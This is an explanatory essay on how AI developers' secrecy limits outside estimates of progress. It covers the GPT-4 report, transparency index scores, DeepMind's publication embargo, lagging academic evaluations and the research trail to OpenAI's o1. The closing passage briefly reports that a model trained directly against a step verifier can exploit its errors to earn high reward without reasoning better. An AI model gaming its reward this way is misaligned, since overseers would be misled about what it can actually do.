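OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for withholding these details. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the secrecy was mainly meant to stop rivals from quickly replicating the model, and that safety would become a reason later, as models became capable of more harm. He also told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in its early years. If the motive was mainly commercial, as he said, the new secrecy was only weak evidence that OpenAI had made a discovery.

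Many researchers objected at the time. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected several of their complaints. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought it misleading to call the document a technical report. Ben Schmidt of Nomic pointed out that nobody could check the training data for biases without knowing what was in it.

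Two critics also questioned what OpenAI was hiding. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought OpenAI had done nothing that others with its resources could not do, and was just protecting its market position. Schmidt suspected a legal motive, because artists had recently sued another company, Stability AI, after finding their work in a public dataset it had used. Neither had inside knowledge, but Schmidt's suspicion has held up fairly well for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also gives copyright lawsuits as a reason for developers to keep quiet about their data. Secrecy about data is therefore even weaker evidence of a technical breakthrough than secrecy about methods.

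### What readers could still learn from the report

The most informative technical part of the GPT-4 report explains how OpenAI predicted the model's performance before it had finished training. It used a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to the compute used to train it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above c. A ten-thousandfold increase is four tenfold increases, so it leaves 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original loss above c.

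OpenAI estimated the constants from small models trained in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to practical ability, the share of programming problems GPT-4 would solve on a benchmark called HumanEval, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI published a chart only for the third easiest group, so readers can't check the results for the other five.

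Outsiders could infer from these results that more compute was still producing better models in 2022, and that OpenAI could roughly predict a model's performance well before paying for a huge training run. They could not use the same curve to make their own forecasts, because OpenAI's charts showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. OpenAI never gave that total, so outsiders have had to estimate it from indirect evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, citing a reasoning test on which larger models had tended to do worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

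The report also revealed how far OpenAI had been ahead of its own products. According to the attached system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. During those months OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so anyone who judged the company by ChatGPT that winter was looking at its second-best model. In the report, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10%. Outsiders rarely get such a clear measurement of the gap between a developer's best internal and public models, and in this case they got it only after the gap had closed.

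The list of contributors, which OpenAI organized by team and role, was a smaller source of information. It included a group working on long context (the ability to handle long documents), a person responsible for synthetic data and a "data flywheel lead". Such titles show what a company assigned people to work on, but not whether the work succeeded. In an interview on launch day, Jakub Pachocki, who led GPT-4's pretraining, told Kahn that the model was larger than its predecessor and had been trained on more data, and that both seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. He gave no numbers for either. His colleague Ryan Lowe said OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write simulated conversations and had then trained it on them.

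OpenAI was more open about how it made GPT-4 safer. For instance, it explained that it had copies of the model check answers against written rules for what counts as a proper refusal, and used the results as a reward in training. The report is a good example of selective publication, since the safety methods reflected well on OpenAI and were less useful to competitors than the methods that made GPT-4 capable.

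### Measuring the decline

When GPT-4 came out, Kambhampati predicted that other companies would follow OpenAI into a "proprietary" phase. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, offers a way to check that prediction. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people can build many products. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, on what each company discloses about its main model, and award a point for every yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and compute. 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and the policies around it. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and companies can contest the results.

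| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The fall from about 58 to 40 has attracted the most attention, but the three averages do not measure the same thing. The average rose in 2024 largely because the researchers stopped relying on what was already public and asked companies to fill in reports. Companies then released new information on nearly 17 indicators each, on average.

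Of the researchers' 100 indicators for 2025, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new and the rest were revisions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, but now it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have.

The group of companies also changed, and four low-scoring newcomers pulled the average down. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives their scores: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49, a drop of 5 or 6 points instead of 17. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven lost about 14 points on average.

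The two steepest falls are Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18. Meta's is easier to interpret because the company filled in its own report both times and lost points in every part of the index. Mistral filled in its own report in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the 2025 one, and reports they compile score about half as much on average as those from companies. Mistral had also changed its main model from one that anyone could download to a closed one. Part of its drop therefore reflects a real change of policy, but the rest may only reflect its unwillingness to answer a questionnaire.

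Better evidence of a decline comes from facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the compute it used, but later withheld both. Google told the researchers that figures for compute and parameters, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for withholding details about GPT-4.

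### Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5

In 2025 some companies released important models without the documents readers had come to expect. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had published a detailed one for Llama 2. It did issue a model card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticized the card as too brief.

Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google released the model publicly in March 2025 and said that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared in late June. Google had called the March version a preview and said in May that the full report would come with the final release.

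In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise. Google and other companies had pledged at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. The lawmakers complained about the delay, the thin model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would stop companies from postponing their reports by calling a release a preview.

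Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. It added that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This settled the question about the institute, but in the statement Nolan quotes, Google did not explain the delay. The lawmakers had the better case on timing, since a safety report is meant to inform people about a model they can already use.

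A late or missing document is not a reliable sign of unusual progress, because companies delay or omit documents for strong and weak models alike. Google was late to document Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as better than its rivals' models. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier, since its own reasoning models did better on many tests. Publication dates are more useful because they show how far the documents lag behind the models. A reader who waited for Google's full report before assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been about three months behind people who tried the model.

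### Why a transparency score is a poor guide to progress

The index was never meant to measure how advanced a company is, but readers might expect it to show which companies disclose enough for outsiders to tell. The total score does this badly, because it gives a point for disclosing how much data workers earn or how a company enforces its usage rules just as it does for disclosing training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a clear example. It published a detailed account of how it trained its reasoning model R1, yet it scored 32, slightly below OpenAI's 35. The share of available points that each company earned shows why:

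| Topic | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 0% |
| Compute | 44% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Safety measures in the model | 20% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% |
| Safety measures for products built on it | 0% | 100% |

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built its model and a good deal about how it managed the consequences, while DeepSeek did the opposite. A regulator or customer might prefer OpenAI's choice, but DeepSeek's is much more informative about how AI is advancing.

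IBM received a record score of 95. It disclosed nearly everything the researchers asked for, including the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model, which it put at about $10 million. But that model is small by the standards of the leading companies, so IBM's openness reveals little about the frontier. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

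Even a single indicator can mislead. The researchers count Meta's reporting on Llama 4 as a partial loss of transparency because Meta gave no number of chips, after reporting 16,000 in 2024. But Meta did give the type of chip and the total of 7.38 million chip-hours, from which a reader can estimate training compute more directly than from the number of chips alone.

The index's 34 indicators on what goes into a model are more useful to readers than its total score. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer on those indicators. All three are now closed about how they build their models, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from their silence.

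### What the law requires

New laws require developers to publish some information, mostly about risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets, and the law doesn't require them to explain how they trained the model.

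The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even if they haven't signed the Act's accompanying code of practice. The code has signatories record technical details, including a model's design and training process, but mainly for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It only encourages signatories to consider publishing this documentation. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. They expect the training summaries to improve transparency about data, which would restore a little of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report in 2023. The architecture, compute and training methods that the report also omitted could stay secret under both laws.

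## Google DeepMind's publication review and what paper counts show

OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 but left out the technical details. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has tightened control at an earlier stage, over which research papers its staff may publish and how soon. DeepMind built its reputation on public breakthroughs such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, so outsiders are used to judging it by its papers.

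### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Some generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals to release a study.

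*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story, reports that three former scientists said the company was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main model, compared with rivals such as GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition alone doesn't explain that, since such a paper would have embarrassed a rival. Perhaps the reviewers also wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

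Google had a particular reason to worry about helping competitors. Its researchers invented the Transformer and published the design. OpenAI used it for GPT-4 and earlier GPT models, while Google was slow to profit from it.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. The company did not deny the embargo in the replies that these outlets relay. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, later confirmed the general shift toward less openness. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying that under commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

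The embargo very probably existed. Seven scientists who had dealt with the review process themselves described it, and the company did not contradict them on the main point, although the scientists were anonymous and some had left the company, perhaps unhappily. There is much less evidence on how often DeepMind used the embargo. None of these accounts gives the number of papers that DeepMind delayed or the number it blocked for good.

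DeepMind's rules matter most for papers on how to build better language models, which are the ones a reader would want when estimating its progress. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked the end of an era of openness, and found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under them. AlphaFold is a poor example, because the embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI, and a tool for biologists reveals little that would help OpenAI.

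### Later changes at DeepMind

The rules do not seem to have loosened since. In August 2026 Nolan still described them as the Financial Times had, and mentioned no revision. That month Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chairman. In September Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. The company could do that without releasing any more of its own results.

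Outsiders learned of the embargo from staff, so a November 2026 dispute over what staff may say matters here. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a Washington Post report that many employees at DeepMind's London laboratory had to sign a clause against disparaging the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One said that the public often hears about harms from AI only when staff speak out. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts. Current staff on older contracts still have a reason to keep quiet, so the lack of new complaints about the publication rules is only weak evidence that DeepMind has relaxed them.

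### What a delay hides

An embargo makes papers old. To see how much a delay could hide, suppose that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year, about its pace since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. The hidden progress is the yearly rise multiplied by the delay in years:

14 × 0.5 = 7 points

Seven points is about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Under the index's formula, if an older model scores 50% on a benchmark, a model 7 points better should score about 64% when the benchmark's slope is 0.08 and about 81% when it is 0.21. An embargo adds to the time researchers need to write a paper and get it approved. If writing and approval take three months, the total delay is nine months and the hidden progress is 10.5 points.

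These figures are an illustration and do not measure DeepMind's lead. The ECI rates models, while most of these papers describe methods. DeepMind can put a new method into Gemini and release the model while the paper is still awaiting publication. Outsiders then see the better scores immediately and learn how they were achieved only later. The 7 points apply to someone who follows DeepMind through its papers alone.

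Readers can correct for a known, fixed delay by treating each new paper as a description of the company six months ago and adding the progress it has probably made since. This correction works only for papers that are eventually published.

### What selection hides

If DeepMind also chooses papers by their results, the published ones are unrepresentative however long a reader waits. In an invented example, a laboratory runs 20 studies comparing its model with a rival's, and each model wins ten. Reviewers approve nine of the favorable studies but only two of the unfavorable ones. Outsiders then see 11 papers, of which nine, or 82%, favor the laboratory's model, even though the two models did equally well overall.

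As in Bayes' rule, the odds that a published result is favorable equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the approval rates for favorable and unfavorable results. Here the true odds are 1:1 and the ratio is 0.9/0.2, so the published odds are 4.5:1, or 82% favorable. More papers would not help, because 1,100 papers selected in the same way would also be 82% favorable, and readers would only become more confident in the wrong answer. To work out the true odds, they would need the approval rates, which a company has little reason to publish.

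Given the preferences the former scientists described, a reader of DeepMind's papers would tend to underrate what the company knows about building models and overrate how well Gemini compares with its competitors. Independent tests can correct the impression of Gemini, since anyone can test a released model, but outsiders have no similar way to check unpublished methods.

In principle, the number of papers could show whether a laboratory's review is delaying papers or selecting among them. Suppose the laboratory normally publishes ten strategic papers a month. If it embargoes all of them for six months, it publishes none during that time and then returns to ten a month. If it blocks four in ten for good, the number falls to six and stays there. A lasting fall therefore suggests selection, as long as the same people are still doing the same kind of work.

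Changes in DeepMind's staff may also affect its paper count. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracks research and engineering staff through public information. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the preceding year, some of them to work related to Gemini. Researchers who move to product work will probably publish less even if no reviewer blocks their papers. Zeki's founder also pointed out that the losses coincided with the tighter publication rules. The rules may therefore have reduced DeepMind's output both by holding papers back and by driving away people who wanted to write them.

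Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Albergotti notes that people at leading laboratories tend to say secrecy hardly affects progress, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. If so, the embargo keeps research from the public for longer than it does from DeepMind's main rivals. Hassabis, however, counts the retreat from open research among the things slowing the field down. If he is right, greater secrecy at every company would be a reason to expect somewhat slower progress inside them.

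### Counting papers and citations

Instead of reading papers closely, some researchers count them, or count how often other papers cite them. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared citations to companies' AI research from 2010 to 2023. Multiplying each company's number of works by its average citations gives a rough total:

| Company | Works | Average citations | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
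| Google | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |

OpenAI ranked first of the five by average but last by total, with only about 2% of their combined citations. The choice of companies matters as much as the choice of measure, because excluding Google, Microsoft and Meta would remove more than 90% of these citations.

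Cumulative citations also favor old papers. If two papers each attract 1,000 citations a year, one from 2020 will have about 6,000 by 2026 and one from 2025 will have about 1,000. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that paper still adds to OpenAI's citation total years after the company stopped publishing such details. A company could publish nothing for several years and keep its place in the ranking.

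Counts also depend on where researchers look. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face publish mostly through their own channels, so a count of conference papers would miss much of their work. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's website.

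### Safety research that stays inside

Strauss and colleagues assembled 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with help from an OpenAI model. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383 of these papers, and six American universities produced the other 795. Safety work made up between 15% and 18% of the companies' papers and 12% or 13% of the universities'. (The ranges reflect an ambiguity about whether the paper's totals for generative AI include safety research.)

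The companies therefore gave at least as large a share of their published work to safety as the universities did, but they concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

A company may publish few papers on a subject because it does little research on it or because it keeps the results private. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives discourage both research and publication, because a company that studies harm from its own product may create evidence for a regulator or a lawsuit. They also state that companies increasingly keep findings internal. Their paper count can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also ends in March 2025, just before the Financial Times story,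 so it provides little evidence about the effect of DeepMind's rules.

Companies clearly leave some safety work unpublished. Strauss and colleagues note that companies revise their models in response to users' experiences and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. To do so, staff must find out what went wrong, and they have user conversations and incident reports that outside researchers can't get. Much of this work is routine product maintenance that wouldn't be expected to appear in a journal. The Financial Times account is more worrying, because a study of where Gemini performs worse than its rivals could easily contain information that matters for safety. There is no reliable estimate of how much important safety research goes unpublished.

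Developers also have innocent reasons for not publishing. A rough experiment may be enough for a team deciding how to train its next model, while a paper needs more comparisons, clearer explanations and weeks of writing. By the time the paper is ready, the model may be out of date and the team busy with another. Publication could also do harm, for example by explaining how to get around a model's safeguards before anyone has fixed them.

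These reasons affect the published record differently. If researchers run out of time, they publish fewer papers, but those papers may be fairly typical of their work, apart from a tendency to write up the most interesting results first. Withholding research because it could be misused skews the record even when the motive is good, because it removes the studies in which a model proved most dangerous, and those are often the ones in which it proved most capable. A lack of time is also hard to separate from company policy. Each extra approval makes publishing more work, and some researchers will decide it isn't worth the trouble, so a company can end up with fewer papers without rejecting any.

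Companies often have innocent reasons for not publishing a safety paper, so outsiders should not infer much from one missing paper. Suppose a company leaves 90% of alarming results and 70% of routine ones unpublished. An alarming result is then only about 1.3 times as likely as a routine one to go unpublished. A reader who thought a particular result had a 10% chance of being alarming should raise that to 12.5% on learning that the company did not publish it. Testimony that a company blocked a specific paper because of its findings would be much stronger evidence.

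### Why academic papers do not fill the gap

University researchers can test models independently and have no product to protect, so their work might supply what the companies leave out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how up to date these researchers' tests are. They searched OpenAlex for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these, they could measure the ECI gap between the model tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

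The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the public frontier, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. That is about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to the frontier was growing by about 4 points a year.

Some researchers test a model that newer ones have overtaken. Others choose a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when its maker offers a better one, such as GPT-4o. Many also leave out the settings they used. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only about a fifth of the full texts stated whether this feature was on. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects a limit of the model or the way the researchers ran it.

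The figure of 10.45 is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the test date, and they had to estimate the rest. If an estimated date is too late, it overstates the gap, because the frontier advanced after the actual test. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months at the same pace. But researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the smaller figure probably understates the gap across the literature. By either figure, the typical paper's model was behind the frontier when it was tested, before any delay in publication.

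Such a paper can still be correct about the model it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments on newer models and do not claim that the results would change. The mistake is to treat a result about one model as a fact about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts encourage this by stating conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not know that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

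These delays add up for someone trying to judge a company's internal progress. Suppose a university team tests a model 10 points behind the public frontier and publishes the results six months later. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the model is by then 17 points behind the best one on sale, and further behind anything its developer has kept for itself. Academic authors, like Epoch AI, can test only the models that a company lets them use.

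## Reasoning models and the papers that preceded OpenAI's o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI researchers had been publishing on mathematical reasoning since 2021, and some had discussed their plans in public. About ten months before the launch, outsiders wrote detailed guesses about the project. Comparing those guesses with what o1's researchers later said is a good test of what a developer's papers reveal.

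OpenAI's papers were a good guide to its direction (the kind of system it was trying to build) but a poor guide to its progress (how far it had got).

### How a reasoning model works

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, which may be too little if it has to answer a hard question immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and build on earlier results. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that models gave better answers when prompted to reason one step at a time, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting.

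Developers of reasoning models also train them to reason this way, using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. If attempts in which the model identifies a mistake and starts again succeed more often than the rest, the model will learn to do this over thousands of problems, even though nobody wrote examples of it. It can then use extra computation at answer time by writing a longer chain of reasoning.

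Extra time helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded after the launch, o1 researcher Noam Brown gave the example of a Sudoku puzzle. Someone with enough time can try possibilities and will recognize the right one. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't discover it by thinking for two years.

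### The public trail to November 2023

In 2021 OpenAI released a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, called GSM8K, with a paper on how to solve them. One model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without one, as Timothy B. Lee recounts in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*. Readers could already see that more computation at answer time might substitute for a much bigger model.

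In the most informative paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), ten OpenAI researchers compared two kinds of verifier. An outcome verifier learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer. Software can label its training data cheaply by comparing answers with a key, but the verifier also learns to approve faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A step verifier, or process reward model, learns from whether each step is correct. To train one, OpenAI paid people to grade 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

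*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a later paper on doing this grading without people, gives the formal definition. For a problem q and a solution with steps x₁, x₂ and so on, the step verifier estimates the probability that step t is correct, given everything before it:

p_t = PRM([q, x₁, …, x_{t−1}], x_t)

OpenAI scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the solution a low score. A ten-step solution in which every step has a probability of 0.99 scores about 0.90. If one of those steps has a probability of 0.3 instead, the score falls to about 0.27.

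The team tested the verifiers on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, with GPT-4 writing many solutions to each. The most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The outcome verifier raised this to 72.4% and the step verifier to 78%, according to Lightman (2023), the paper's first author, in his July talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

OpenAI had used the grades only to choose among finished solutions. In the paper, the researchers called training the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and said they had intentionally left it out. Lightman likewise told his audience that it was an open question how to train models to write better solutions in the first place. Asked about synthetic data, he said nobody had conclusive findings on how to use a big model to improve itself.

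OpenAI's hiring pointed the same way. In 2023 it recruited Brown, who had built the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level and then worked on the negotiation game Diplomacy at Meta. His programs searched through possible moves before acting, and in June he announced that he would try to make such methods "truly general". He thought answers might become 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but that people would accept this for a new cancer drug. In September he advertised for engineers to work on multi-step reasoning. His post, quoted in the AI Explained video *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?*, mentioned the 78% result and added, "Our new plans are even more ambitious".

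### The Q* reports

On November 22, 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters and The Information reported on a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) reported that staff had sent the board a letter about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its source said the model, given vast computing resources, solved math problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic.

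The reported ability to do grade-school math didn't show how far OpenAI had progressed. Lightman had said in July that GPT-4 already solved about 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. The result could still have impressed insiders if, for example, a much smaller model had achieved it or scores were rising quickly with more computation, but the article didn't give enough detail to tell.

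### What outsiders predicted

Two days later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published the most specific guess in *The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023). He thought the name might refer to Q-values, which estimate the future reward of an action, and A\*, a classic search algorithm. He therefore proposed that OpenAI was combining step verifiers with Tree of Thoughts, a published method in which a model explores several branches of reasoning, and then training on the results with reinforcement learning. He called this "much smaller of a leap than people believe".

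In December Lee also guessed that Q* would combine a language model with the kind of search used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and ideally with reinforcement learning. He doubted that a model could usefully backtrack just by writing more text, which he said "wouldn't scale well". He also suspected that general reasoning would need "a more fundamental architectural innovation".

The AI Explained video focused on computation at answer time, and its narrator found the sentence about the natural next step. He imagined OpenAI using the extra computation to generate a huge number of solutions and pick the best with an improved step verifier. He admitted that he couldn't explain the name and might be entirely wrong.

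Two other people quoted in the video came closer to what later worked. Peter Liu of Google DeepMind pointed to STaR, an existing technique in which a model learns from its own solutions that reached the right answer. He noted that math suited this kind of self-improvement because software can check the results more or less automatically. Lukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher, had said in a little-watched talk that models then produced chains of thought only when prompted, "but maybe you need to do some fine tuning, some learning". He expected a lot of work on this in the coming years and called it a very hard problem.

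Pessimists also saw that language models were missing something. Willison (2023) quoted Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, as saying that current language models "aren't going to make it" to superintelligence, partly because they could not plan. Howard identified much the same weakness that OpenAI was working on, but drew the opposite conclusion about what to expect from language models.

These forecasters were mostly right that OpenAI would improve reasoning with reinforcement learning and use more computation on each answer. Their most common mistake was to expect an explicit search through a tree of possible steps, as in AlphaGo. The project's name and Brown's career both encouraged this expectation.

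Names also misled people inside OpenAI. The company renamed the project Strawberry in 2024, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*. When people online began asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry", the team feared a leak. Brown told Sequoia Capital that, as far as the team knew, it was a complete coincidence.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) confirmed this direction, reporting that the company had trained o1 with "large-scale reinforcement learning" to improve its chains of thought. Two charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult math exam for high-school students, rising steadily with more computation in training and with more at answer time. Both charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying it. As with GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose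 the amounts of computation. It also left out the model's size, the training problems and how it rewarded good reasoning.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the AIME problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The method from the 2021 paper was therefore still useful, but it took 1,000 attempts per problem to add 19 points. Most of the improvement came from better reasoning in a single attempt, and OpenAI had not published how it achieved that.

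OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead. It cited user experience, a wish to monitor the model's uncensored thoughts for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. Rivals could otherwise have trained their own models on the reasoning. Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private.

### Where the published method fell short

The researchers' later account explains why outsiders had trouble guessing the method. Brown said the team had been convinced that something in this direction would work, but that "the actual path to get here was never clear" and much of the research had failed. They had discussed how to make a model backtrack and recognize its mistakes. When they let a model think for longer, partly as a baseline, it began to do both by itself.

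Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when a model trained this way beat all the specialized systems his team had built for math. He had thought he would never see a model that only predicts the next token go back and correct itself. Lee, an outsider, had made a similar mistake about backtracking. Lightman was one of the people closest to the work and did not expect the result, so a careful reader of his papers could hardly have been confident of it.

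OpenAI still hasn't said exactly how it rewarded o1 in training, so the best evidence on what works comes from later research. The step verifier that did best in 2023 worked poorly as the main source of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a model trained directly against a step verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors and earn high scores without reasoning any better. Using a verifier to choose among finished solutions carries less of this risk, because the model writing them is not being trained against it.

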